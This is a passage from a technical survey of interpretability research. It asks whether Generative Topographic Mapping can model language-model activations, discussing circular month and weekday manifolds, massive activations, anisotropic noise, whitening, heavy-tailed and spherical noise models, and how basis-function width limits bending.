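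When $i$ and $j$ are months, the value $M_{ij}$ depends almost entirely on the gap between them, so March and April have about the same value as September and October. This symmetry lets us write $M_{ij} = C(i-j)$, where the gap wraps round from December to January. Each row of the table is then the row above, shifted by one place.

Every table of this kind has waves as its eigenvectors. Multiplying it by a wave that completes $k$ cycles a year gives

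$$\sum_{j} C(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi k j}{12} = \lambda_k \cos\frac{2\pi k i}{12}, \qquad \lambda_k = \sum_{m} C(m)\cos\frac{2\pi k m}{12}$$

which is the same wave, rescaled by $\lambda_k$. The sine wave with the same number of cycles has the same factor, so the waves come in pairs.

The slowest waves have the largest factors because the association between months fades smoothly as the gap between them grows. PCA removes the constant wave, and the slowest remaining pair completes one cycle a year. This pair gives month $j$ the coordinates $\cos(2\pi j/12)$ and $\sin(2\pi j/12)$, multiplied by a common factor, which places the twelve months on a circle. The faster waves have smaller amplitudes and produce the ripples.

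Historical years do not wrap round. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they no longer fit a whole number of cycles, and the result is an open, rippled curve. Karkada and colleagues solved both cases for an association that fades exponentially, which matches the statistics of months and years in real text. For a closed loop with many evenly spaced words, the amplitude of the $n$th pair of waves is

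$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

where a larger $\sigma$ means slower fading. It follows that the first pair can hold at most $6/\pi^2$, or about 61%, of the variance. A flat plot of such a loop shows a clean circle but leaves out at least 39% of the variance. A GTM with a single latent dimension could follow the whole curve, given enough basis functions.

The researchers took a table for 25,000 words from the English Wikipedia, erased every entry for a pair of months and computed embeddings of 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, leaving out May, which is also an ordinary verb. The circle survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" goes with December and "beach" with August, so the remaining entries still contain information about the time of year. The factors for the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, and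 erasing $12^2 = 144$ entries hardly affects them.

Activations from a large language model also match the predicted shapes well, but this evidence is empirical. The theory does not cover how a transformer adapts each vector to its context. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer. The theory also does not apply directly to Haiku's character count, because a running count is not a word that occurs next to other words. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) offers a more general theory, in which cosine similarity between activations can encode the length of the shortest path along a manifold. If this theory is right, the path lengths that an analyst measures on a GTM could reflect how closely related the concepts are.

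### Sheets with two coordinates

Most GTMs have two latent dimensions, so they match sheets better than curves. Karkada and colleagues found that the leading components for 48 US states vary slowly across the map, as their theory predicts. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) recovered a map of the night sky from most of the open models they tested, which have around 100 billion parameters. The map is a sphere, and the median error for objects left out of the fit was as low as 12° to 21°, depending on the model.

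Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a sheet whose coordinates they could set. They gave the small model Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The model has a separate token for each number, so its prediction of the next number is a complete distribution over them. After about 100 numbers, this prediction closely matches the bell curve that generated the list.

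The researchers collected activations at the commas, where the model predicts the next number. When they held $\sigma$ at 100 and varied $\mu$ from 300 to 700, the activations followed a smooth and strongly curved path. When they held $\mu$ at 500 and varied $\sigma$ from 20 to 200, the activations followed another such path, which the researchers describe as orthogonal to the first. Models from two other families, LFM and OLMo, gave similar shapes.

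The curvature matters for steering. Sarfati and colleagues took activations for a mean of 300 and moved them in a straight line towards those for 700. By the time the predicted mean reached 500, the predicted spread was far too large. They then drew a smooth curve, called a spline, through the average activation for each mean. Moving the activations along this curve kept the predicted spread close to 100.

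The two paths are slices through a sheet on which the mean and the spread both vary. The simplest way to reconstruct the rest of the sheet is to add the two movements together:

$$c(\mu,\sigma) \approx c_0 + \left[c_\mu(\mu) - c_\mu(\mu_0)\right] + \left[c_\sigma(\sigma) - c_\sigma(\sigma_0)\right]$$

Here $c_0$ is the average activation where the slices cross, at $\mu_0 = 500$ and $\sigma_0 = 100$, and $c_\mu$ and $c_\sigma$ are splines along the slices. For other combinations of mean and spread, the researchers found that these predictions did not match the true averages on the sheet. They plotted the mismatch but did not quantify it. They tentatively suggest that the mean and the spread interact, so that changing one alters the effect of the other.

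A two-dimensional GTM can model such interactions because each of its basis functions is a bump that depends on both latent coordinates. It would need data from across the sheet, including combinations far from either slice. Ordinary prompts supply some of these combinations. When the mean of a list jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the predicted mean followed quickly, but the predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. These activations would make a good first test for a GTM because the sheet has two dimensions and the right coordinates are known.

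### A ring or seven clusters

A smooth curve through a few averages doesn't show whether the points between them represent anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this for the weekday circle in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They moved the activation around the circle at a steady speed in an early layer and measured the effect on the output. The output changed slowly near each day and rapidly between days, in a pattern like seven steps.

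Gupta and colleagues found little evidence that the gaps between days on the ring encode the time of day. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shift an activation towards the previous or next day. Gupta and colleagues found such shifts too, but for clock times they were at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Steering the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, whereas equally large moves off the ring changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days moved activations towards the centre of the ring rather than into the gaps.

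The researchers also collected 49,678 short excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day of the week. In the plane of the ring, the activations for a single day had a scatter of 0.65 ring radii, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. The researchers then replaced the final word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions from each one. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and seven distinct clusters appeared. Most of the original scatter came from the preceding text, which had shifted the activations for all seven days together.

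A scatter of 0.65 radii in a plane corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.46 radii in each direction, so neighbouring days are just under two standard deviations apart. Two equal, round Gaussian clusters that close together merge into a single peak. A GTM or other density model fitted to the raw activations in this plane could therefore describe the days as a continuous ring, even though they form seven clusters once the shared shifts are removed. An analyst can remove those shifts only by knowing which word to replace.

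The finding may not hold for continuous concepts such as colour, which the researchers have not tested. Weekdays are discrete, so they are especially likely to form clusters.

### Curves that the model may not use

A model can also represent a quantity on a curve without using the curvature. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct which of two two-digit numbers was larger. The activations for the numbers lie on a curve, but a single direction in layer 13 had a strong effect on the comparison. The model copies the first number to the position of the second and adds the two along separate directions. On the plane these directions span, a straight line separates the cases where the first number is larger from those where the second is.

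The direction that tracks a number's size may serve a different purpose from the rest of the curve. In a follow-up paper, *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) trained a network with one attention layer to output the largest number so far in a sequence. Its vectors for the numbers 1 to 1,000 formed a curve, with 70% of the variance along one direction that tracked size. Swapping only this component between two numbers changed which number the network selected at 40% of the relevant positions, but changed its output at fewer than 1%. Swapping everything else changed the output at 92% of positions and the selection at fewer than 3%. The researchers do not claim that large models separate selection and output in this way. Still, a GTM fitted to such vectors would give each number a position on the curve without showing that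 the network uses one component mainly to select a number and the rest mainly to output it.

### Shapes found with labels

In almost all of these studies, the researchers chose a known variable, such as the character count, the weekday or the mean of a list, then grouped the activations by its value and usually averaged each group. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* found curved shapes for age, temperature and colour in Llama-3.1-8B by changing one of these values at a time in a template sentence. According to the paper, calling the shapes manifolds is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

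Averaging activations within groups makes shapes much clearer. If single activations scatter independently around their group's centre by a typical distance $s$, the mean of $n$ of them lies about $s/\sqrt{n}$ from that centre. With 10,000 tokens per group, the means are a hundred times less scattered than the tokens, so they can trace a fine curve even when the cloud of activations is far thicker than the curve is long. The 95% in the character-count study is a share of the variance among the 150 means, so it does not measure how much of the variation among all activations the curve accounts for.

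Averages can also make a shape look more orderly than it is. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in three open models from the Gemma-2 and Qwen3 families. For the nesting depth of brackets and the column of a table, a single direction accounted for more than 90% of the variance among the mean activations. Indentation in code needed two or three directions, and the size of numbers needed four or five, with no clear order along them. In one model, however, the means for bracket depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction and depth 0 stands apart, so much of the variance may reflect whether a token is inside brackets rather than how deeply it is nested. Bassi and Tomar also warn that a neat line of means does not imply that individual tokens lie near it.

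Some discoveries relied less on labels. Engels and colleagues grouped the directions in GPT-2's SAE dictionaries into 1,000 clusters and scored each cluster on whether it formed a shape that does not break down into simpler parts. The circles for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, but the researchers had already spotted them by eye, and they found few other shapes they could interpret. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study line breaks with probes alone. They made little progress because they did not know that the model tracks the character count and the line width separately, and they identified the right variables only after looking at dictionary features. Gurnee and colleagues call for methods that can detect such shapes without supervision. Reading SAE features one by one is a poor substitute for such methods because SAEs tend to split a curve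 among many features.

The main attraction of a GTM is that it needs no labels, so it could in principle reveal a curve for a variable that nobody had thought to look for. But each M-step reduces the squared distance in all dimensions at once, so a curve that holds 1% of the variance has to compete with whatever makes up the other 99%. An analyst can narrow the data beforehand, for example to tokens that name a weekday, but this relies on a label again.

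## Does the Gaussian noise assumption hold for residual streams?

A GTM treats everything off the sheet as noise and describes that noise with a single number, $\beta$. For a residual stream, this predicts that the scatter is equally wide in every direction, follows a Gaussian distribution, and is the same everywhere on the sheet. Under a Gaussian, a coordinate lies at least six standard deviations from its expected value only about twice in a billion cases. Measurements clearly contradict the first two predictions and cast doubt on the third.

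### A few enormous coordinates

The largest violations are massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes them in Llama 2 and other models. "Activation" here means a single coordinate, not the whole vector, and it counts as massive if its size is over 100 and roughly 1,000 or more times the median. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. Massive activations occur in only two of that model's 4,096 coordinates, and only at the first token of a text and the first full stop or line break. In some other models they also occur at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

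Their values hardly change from one text to another, but the model depends on them. Setting them to zero in one early layer reduced average accuracy on five standard tests from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values made no difference, so they work as constants.

Newer models also have massive activations. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran the same 5,000 texts through 24 models and found them in 20. The largest values ranged from the hundreds in some Qwen3.5 models to almost 700,000 in a Gemma 3 model. Model size matters within some families, but size alone does not explain the differences. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, measured peaks in the Pythia models of 83 times the median at 14 million parameters and 3,200 times at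 12 billion.

Massive activations are largest in the middle layers, where researchers often collect their data. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) attribute this pattern to one or two early layers that write huge values into the residual stream. The values stay there until a late layer cancels them by adding their opposites. Whether a token produces massive activations depends much more on its position than on its meaning. In the seven models they tested, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first in the text.

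### Where they come from

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace the huge values to a feed-forward block, another name for an MLP. For the affected coordinates, its output is roughly

$$\lambda\,(s^{\mathsf T}\tilde h)^2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the block's input, $s$ is a fixed trigger direction and $\lambda$ is very large. Few tokens have inputs that point along $s$, but the first token nearly always does. It can attend only to itself, so the attention block before it applies the same linear map in every text.

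Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a simplification behind this formula held in only one of the six models they checked. In their account, a single input coordinate is the trigger. In Llama 3.2 1B it is coordinate 894, which had a value of 8.8 at the first token of one example, while every other coordinate was below 2. When they fed the block random vectors, moving the largest value into coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but moving it into either of two other coordinates did not. In both accounts, the output grows with the square of the trigger and has a nearly fixed direction, so the outliers lie close to a single ray and are easy to remove.

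It is less clear whether models need these values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that an extra normalisation step after each block cut the peak from 3,818 to 520. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. This suggests that massive activations are a by-product of the usual design. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that they help during training by weakening the large gradients that flow back to the first token because later tokens attend heavily to it.

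In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) tested the by-product theory by splitting the residual stream into a scratch space and a protected channel for the answer. The outlier formed again in the protected channel, which Vemula takes as evidence that the model needs it. However, a standard model with normalised attention inputs lost the concentration on the first token and predicted text about as well. The models were also small, with at most 290 million parameters. The experiment shows that outliers form readily, but not that models need them.

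An analyst has to locate the outlier coordinates separately in each model, because they can change with the random seed. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their seed, and the three largest coordinates did not overlap between runs. Their peak size depended on weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero during training.

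### What one outlier does to a fit

Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates, and 4,095 of them scatter around a node's image with a variance of 1. Together they add about 4,095 to the squared distance from that image. If the remaining coordinate is off by 300, it adds 90,000, about 22 times as much as the others combined.

Llama 2's actual values are worse. The squares of the two largest coordinates at the first token, 2,622 and 1,547, add up to 9.27 million. Averaged over a text of 4,096 tokens, that is 2,263 per token, all from one token. If the other coordinates roughly follow a bell curve with a median size of 0.2, together they contribute about 360 per token. A single direction would then account for about 86% of the variance in the data set. A GTM starts from the first two principal components, so one of its two latent dimensions would begin by separating first tokens from everything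 else. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports a related effect within single texts, where activations in the middle layers appear to collapse into a few dominant directions, mainly because of the first token.

The simplest remedy is to drop the affected tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors at these tokens point in almost the same direction whatever the token is, so dropping them loses little information. Luo and colleagues skipped only the marker that opens a document, but this is not always enough, because full stops and line breaks can be affected too. Dropping every token whose vector has a very large coordinate is safer.

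Standardising the coordinates (dividing each one by its standard deviation) is a poor substitute. If one token in $n$ has a huge value in a coordinate and the others are near zero, the standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of that value. After the division, the outlier becomes $\sqrt{n}$ and adds $n$ to the squared distance. With 4,096 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, this still equals the contribution of all the other coordinates together. The division also shrinks the ordinary tokens' values in that coordinate to almost nothing.

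Standardising is more useful after the outlying tokens have been dropped. Some coordinates are moderately large at many tokens, and Sun, Chen and colleagues counted 10 of these in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. None of the 10 had massive activations, so dropping the outlying tokens does not remove their large values.

A third option is to change the noise model. Vellido (2006), in *Missing data imputation through GTM as a mixture of t-distributions*, replaced the Gaussians in a GTM with Student-t distributions, which have heavier tails. The new model, the t-GTM, still has a sheet and responsibilities, but each data point gets an extra weight in the M-step:

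$$w_{kn} = \frac{\nu + D}{\nu + \beta\,\lVert y(x_k) - t_n\rVert^2}$$

The parameter $\nu$ sets how heavy the tails are, and the model approaches the Gaussian GTM as $\nu$ grows. A typical point has $\beta\lVert y(x_k)-t_n\rVert^2 \approx D$, so its weight is about 1. With $\nu = 5$, the point with one coordinate off by 300 noise standard deviations has a weight of $4{,}101/94{,}100$, or about 0.04.

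Vellido's update for the noise variance multiplies the squared distance by this weight. The product cannot exceed $(\nu + D)/\beta$, which is only slightly more than an ordinary point contributes, so no single token can raise the variance estimate much. But the weight applies to the whole vector, so a t-GTM lets some tokens scatter more than others while keeping each token's scatter equal in all directions.

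### Unequal variance

Even without the outliers, activations are anisotropic, meaning they do not spread equally in all directions. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) describe the usual symptom, which is that vectors for unrelated text lie in a narrow cone and have high cosine similarity. Researchers have attributed this to the training objective, rare words and the attention mechanism, but have not settled the question.

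A GTM can fit activations that lie in a narrow cone, because its constant basis function can move the whole sheet away from the origin. The scatter around the centre of the cloud is a harder problem, because it is much wider in some directions than in others. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measured what single layers of a Llama model add to the stream over 4,096 tokens, and found that each layer's contributions cluster in about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. The stream is a sum of many such contributions, so its spread could be more even, but nothing in the architecture makes it equal in every direction.

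The GTM's update for $1/\beta$ averages the squared distances over all dimensions. Suppose the noise has a variance of 25 in 100 dimensions and 0.4 in the other 3,996. The average is

$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \frac{100 \times 25 + 3{,}996 \times 0.4}{4{,}096} \approx 1$$

which is wrong in every direction. If the sheet runs through the noisy dimensions, the responsibilities become far too confident.

To see by how much, take two nodes whose images $m_1$ and $m_2$ are a distance $\delta$ apart. Let $u$ be the data point's distance from their midpoint, measured along the line towards $m_1$. The parts of the squared distances perpendicular to this line are identical and cancel, which leaves

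$$\lVert t - m_2\rVert^2 - \lVert t - m_1\rVert^2 = \left(u + \tfrac{\delta}{2}\right)^2 - \left(u - \tfrac{\delta}{2}\right)^2 = 2u\delta$$

The log odds, which are the logarithm of the ratio between the two responsibilities, are half of this difference times $\beta$:

$$\ln\frac{R_1}{R_2} = \beta\,\delta\,u$$

If the true noise along the line has variance $v$ and is uncorrelated with the noise in other directions, the correct log odds are $\delta u / v$. The fitted model's log odds are too large by a factor of $\beta v$, which is 25 when $v = 25$ and $\beta = 1$.

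For example, suppose the nodes are 5 units apart, which is one true standard deviation, and the data point lies 1 unit from the midpoint on the side of $m_1$. The correct log odds are $5/25 = 0.2$, so the first node has a probability of 55%. The fitted model gives log odds of 5 and a probability of 99.3%. Moreover, 31% of the points that come from the first node land nearer to the second, and the model usually assigns these to the wrong node with more than 95% probability. On the map, the posterior mean and mode would nearly coincide, and the plot would look much sharper than the data justify.

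In low-noise dimensions, the model instead understates the log odds. The factor is 2.5 where the true variance is 0.4, so the model can blur a fine curve that is clear in the data.

### The number of dimensions is not the problem

It is tempting to blame these errors on the sheer number of dimensions, but truly isotropic noise causes no such trouble. Suppose the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, $\beta$ has the correct value of $1/\sigma^2$, and the data point comes from the first node. Then $u = \delta/2 + \sigma z$, where $z$ is a random number from a standard bell curve. With $r = \delta/\sigma$ for the spacing of the nodes relative to the noise, the log odds become

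$$\ln\frac{R_1}{R_2} = \frac{r^2}{2} + r z$$

The number of dimensions does not appear. Nodes one standard deviation apart are as hard to tell apart in 4,096 dimensions as in two.

This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a 1% difference in squared distance mattered far more in 2,048 dimensions than in 12. The typical squared distance grows with the number of dimensions, so 1% of it is a larger amount in 2,048. For a typical point, that 1% corresponds to nodes about 4.5 standard deviations apart in 2,048 dimensions but only about 0.35 apart in 12, and this difference in spacing is why the odds differ.

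### Whitening and better noise models

Whitening removes unequal variance before the fit. It rotates and rescales the data so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated:

$$t' = \Sigma^{-1/2}\,(t - \bar t)$$

Here $\bar t$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of every coordinate and the covariance of every pair of coordinates. For 4,096 dimensions, $\Sigma$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, so the analyst needs many more tokens than dimensions to estimate it well.

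The more serious problem is that $\Sigma$ includes the variation the analyst wants to find. If a curve accounts for most of the variance in six directions, whitening reduces those directions to 6/4,096 of the total variance, about 0.15%. It also magnifies thousands of low-variance directions that may contain nothing of interest. Keeping only the leading principal components limits the magnification but can discard a small curve.

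The method requires the covariance of the noise alone. An analyst with labels, such as the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, could subtract each group's mean, estimate the covariance from what remains, and use it to whiten the activations. But this requires knowing the variable in advance, and the main appeal of a GTM is that it can be used without that knowledge.

Another approach is to let the noise follow the sheet. The noise at node $k$ could have the covariance

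$$\Sigma_k = \frac{1}{\beta} I + \eta\, J_k J_k^{\mathsf T}$$

where the columns of $J_k$ are the derivatives $\partial y/\partial x_1$ and $\partial y/\partial x_2$ at that node. The second term adds variance along the sheet and leaves the perpendicular directions alone. In the example above, a value of $\eta$ that adds 24 along the line between the nodes corrects the overconfidence. But a two-dimensional sheet has only two such directions, so the other 98 noisy dimensions keep the wrong variance. The local subspace models that Bishop and colleagues list among their 1998 extensions of the GTM point towards a more flexible noise model.

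*1-DREAM* also separates two kinds of scatter. Transverse noise is the scatter of points around a filament of stars or gas, and it can hold useful information about the filament. Background noise consists of points that belong to no filament, and *1-DREAM* removes it before fitting. Tokens unrelated to the concept on the sheet are a kind of background, but every node in a GTM has the same weight and the same noise, so the sheet has to account for all the tokens. Adding one very wide Gaussian to the mixture, with its own weight, would let the model account for unrelated tokens separately from the sheet.

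### Noise that varies over the map

The amount of scatter may also vary across the sheet. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, Bernas and colleagues found that the input vectors of rare tokens move more between training checkpoints than those of common tokens, with a correlation of about $-0.5$ between a token's mean movement and the logarithm of its frequency. This evidence is indirect because it concerns movement during training rather than scatter between contexts. The widening features for Haiku's character count also suggest that the count becomes less precise along the curve.

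The obvious remedy is a separate noise variance for each node:

$$\frac{1}{\beta_k} = \frac{1}{D\,g_k}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_{kn}\,\lVert y(x_k) - t_n\rVert^2$$

A single node could now settle on one data point and shrink its noise to zero, causing the runaway fit seen in the worked example. Making $\ln \beta$ a smooth function of latent position, with few basis functions, reduces this risk.

The other danger is that the number of dimensions now matters. Suppose two nodes have noise variances of 1 and 1.1, and a data point has a squared distance of exactly $D$ from both. Their Gaussian densities differ in log odds by

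$$\frac{D}{2}\left(\ln 1.1 + \frac{1}{1.1} - 1\right) \approx 0.0022\,D$$

The log-odds are negligible in 12 dimensions, but in 4,096 dimensions they are about 9, or odds of roughly 8,000 to 1 in favour of the first node, even though the point is equally far from both. A 10% difference in noise would then outweigh the point's position, and the map could sort tokens by how much they scatter instead of by what they represent. Sharing one $\beta$ across nodes is also inaccurate, but it may be safer for residual streams.

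### Length and direction

Distance in the residual stream also differs from what later layers respond to, because a typical transformer normalises each vector's length before every block. Sun, Canziani and colleagues write the common version of this step as

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{D}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

leaving out a learned scale for each coordinate. Doubling $h$ does not change the result, so the next block receives the same input. The length still has some effect, since a longer vector turns less when a later layer adds something to it. McClendon and colleagues conclude that the computation depends on direction "far more than" on scale.

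A GTM's noise model treats a change in a vector's length the same as an equally large change in its direction. If each of 4,096 dimensions has unit variance, a typical vector has a length of 64, and lengthening it by 10% or turning it by 5.7° moves it about 6.4 units. After normalization, though, only the turn changes the next block's input. If lengths vary a lot between tokens, one of the GTM's latent dimensions could end up tracking length.

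The remedy is to divide each activation by its length and use a noise model on the sphere. The simplest is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which plays the role of a round Gaussian cloud:

$$p(t \mid \mu) \propto e^{\kappa\,\mu^{\mathsf T} t}$$

Here $t$ and the centre $\mu$ both have length 1, and a larger $\kappa$ means a tighter cluster. On the sphere, $\lVert t-\mu\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\mu^{\mathsf T}t$, so the responsibilities are the same as those of an ordinary GTM with $\beta = \kappa$. Only the M-step is harder, because the centres must be $W\phi(x)/\lVert W\phi(x)\rVert$ to stay on the sphere, and the best $W$ can no longer be found by solving linear equations. Researchers have fitted distributions on the sphere to activations, but without a GTM's smooth sheet.

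Dividing by length also limits the effect of massive activations, because the squared distance between two points on a sphere of radius 1 is at most 4. The first tokens of different texts gather in one small cluster instead of dominating the fit. There is some practical evidence that normalising helps. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied independent component analysis (ICA), which splits data into statistically independent parts, to the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. With a million activations per layer and a strict convergence test, ICA converged on 2 layers with the raw vectors and 8 with the normalised ones. But a von Mises–Fisher cluster is still equally wide in all directions along the sphere, so this remedy does not address anisotropy.

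### Scatter that is not bell-shaped

Whitening makes the variances equal, but it does not make the scatter Gaussian. ICA relies on the non-Gaussian structure that can remain. It assumes that each data point is a sum of independent sources, $t = As$, and estimates the sources $s$ without knowing the mixing matrix $A$. Whitening the data first determines $A$ up to an unknown rotation.

If all the sources were Gaussian, the method could not identify their original directions from the data. Independent Gaussian sources with unit variance have a density proportional to $e^{-\lVert s\rVert^2/2}$, which depends only on the length of $s$ and so stays the same under every rotation.

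Non-Gaussian sources do leave a trace. A common measure is excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and large for a quantity that is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. For independent sources with unit variance and excess kurtoses $\kappa_i$, the projection onto a unit vector $w$ has an excess kurtosis of

$$\kappa(w) = \sum_i w_i^4\,\kappa_i$$

If all the sources have the same positive kurtosis, the projection's excess kurtosis is largest when $w$ picks out a single source and smallest when it mixes them equally. ICA therefore searches for the least Gaussian projections. A concept that is fully present in 1% of tokens and absent from the rest has an excess kurtosis of 95. An equal mixture of 1,000 such concepts has an excess kurtosis of 0.095, which is almost indistinguishable from a Gaussian.

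Liu and Han found this pattern in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They normalised a million activations per layer and projected them onto thousands of random directions, directions from published SAEs, and ICA directions. The projections onto random directions were close to Gaussian, those onto SAE directions were clearly less so, and those onto ICA directions were the least Gaussian. The ICA result is expected because ICA selects for non-Gaussian directions. The SAE result is more informative because SAE training does not select for kurtosis directly. The noise assumption would therefore pass a check along random directions even if the scatter consisted entirely of sparse concepts.

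The directions also tend to have recognisable meanings. Expert annotators could label 142 of 150 randomly chosen components, and were highly confident about 127. One component in GPT-2 responded to the word "after" and had an excess kurtosis of 298. Others responded to scientific citations (kurtosis 33) and video game language (31). Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context to become active (rank correlations of $-0.41$ to $-0.50$). Part of what a GTM would model as noise is therefore information about other concepts, and the part closest to Gaussian may include concepts that depend on long stretches of text.

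The failure of the Gaussian assumption probably harms the density more than the map. The log odds between two nodes depend only on the scatter along the line joining them. If many concepts each add a little to that scatter and none dominates, their sum is close to Gaussian, and a Gaussian with the right variance gives sensible responsibilities. The density depends on the scatter in every direction, so a Gaussian will give too little probability to tokens in which a rare concept is strongly present. A GTM used to flag unusual activations would then wrongly flag ordinary but specialised text.

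Student-t noise helps model the heavy tails, but it makes them equally heavy in all directions, whereas each sparse concept has its own direction. Running ICA first and giving each component its own heavy-tailed distribution would fit activations from ordinary text better, but the M-step would no longer be a simple least-squares problem. A simpler option is to remove the components an annotator has labelled as irrelevant and fit the GTM to the rest. That could work for a narrow question about a single concept, provided the removed components do not contain part of that concept's curve.

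## Can one smooth sheet pass through a model's activations?

A GTM needs a sheet with roughly the same shape as the data, as well as a good noise model. With enough basis functions, a smooth sheet can pass close to any finite set of points, but it may have to fold so tightly that the map is unreadable. Tight bends, empty gaps, closed loops, branches and sharp points all make a readable map harder to fit, and most have at least a partial remedy.

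### Tight bends

To see how strongly the width of the basis functions limits bending, suppose the latent space is a ring, with positions $\theta$ from 0 to $2\pi$, and $M$ Gaussian bumps sit at equal intervals around it. The usual setting makes each bump twice as wide as the spacing, so the width is $b = 4\pi/M$. To make the sheet ripple $q$ times around the ring in one data dimension, let the weight of the bump at $\theta_m$ be $a\cos(q\theta_m)$. Adding up the bumps gives

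$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} a\cos(q\theta_m)\,\phi(\theta-\theta_m) \;\approx\; s_q\, a\cos(q\theta), \qquad s_q = 2\sqrt{2\pi}\;e^{-b^2q^2/2}$$

This is the same wave, rescaled by $s_q$. The approximation omits faster waves, which are negligible here. The factor $s_q$ shrinks quickly as $q$ grows because a wide bump spans both crests and troughs, which largely cancel.

With 10 bumps, $b$ is 1.26, and $s_q$ is 2.28 for one cycle but only 0.0041 for three. A ripple of three cycles therefore needs weights about 550 times as large as those for a single cycle of the same height. With 30 bumps, the ratio is only 2. For $M$ bumps, the ratio is $e^{4b^2}$, which equals $e^{64\pi^2/M^2}$.

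The ridge penalty discourages large weights, so it flattens fast ripples first. Suppose $N$ data points lie evenly around the ring and the responsibilities already put each one in the right place. To fit a ripple of height $A$, the M-step chooses the $a$ that minimises

$$\frac{N}{2}\left(s_q a - A\right)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\frac{M}{2}\,a^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero shows how much of the ripple survives:

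$$\frac{s_q a}{A} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\alpha M}{\beta N s_q^2}}$$

With 10,000 data points, a noise variance of 1 and the mild penalty from the pipeline experiment ($\alpha = 0.1$), a 10-bump model keeps practically all the height of a single cycle but only 14% of the height of a three-cycle ripple. It treats the rest as noise. Using 30 bumps raises the 14% to more than 99.9%, and keeping 10 bumps but using a million points would raise it to 94%. The penalty therefore matters most for small, carefully selected data sets, such as tokens that name a weekday.

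The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku has ripples like these. They also appear in the formula that Karkada and colleagues derived for closed loops of words, where the three-cycle wave is always at least a third as high as the single-cycle wave.

Narrower bumps also help. If the bumps are as wide as the spacing between them, fitting three cycles with 10 bumps takes weights only about 5 times as large as fitting one. But Svensén warns that the sheet loses its smoothness if the bumps are so narrow that they hardly overlap.

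Adding bumps is safer but takes more computation on a two-dimensional sheet, where 30 bumps along each side make 900. The map also needs more nodes. Bishop and colleagues recommend about 100 nodes within two widths of each bump's centre, or about two nodes per bump with the usual width. The map would then need about 1,800 nodes instead of 400, and each round of fitting would require over four times as many distance calculations.

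### Stiffness that varies over the map

A standard GTM has one bump width and one penalty for the whole map, so an analyst who allows tight bends in one region allows them everywhere. *Constructing Generative Topographic Mapping by Variational Bayes with ARD Hierarchical Prior* (Yamaguchi, 2013) criticizes the single penalty for this reason, and *Bayesian inference for GTM using non-stationary Gaussian process* (Yamaguchi, 2013) proposes a GTM whose smoothness can differ between regions.

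This version replaces the basis functions with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. The analyst specifies how strongly the heights of the sheet at any two latent positions should be correlated before seeing any data. Kusaba, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Recreation of the Periodic Table with an Unsupervised Machine Learning Algorithm*, used a model of this type called GTM-LDLV. The name refers to a length-scale and variance that depend on the latent variable. The image of node $u$ is $g(u)\,h(u)$, where $g$ is a positive number that sets the overall scale and $h$ sets the shape. For a latent space with $L$ dimensions, the correlation between the values of $h$ at two nodes is

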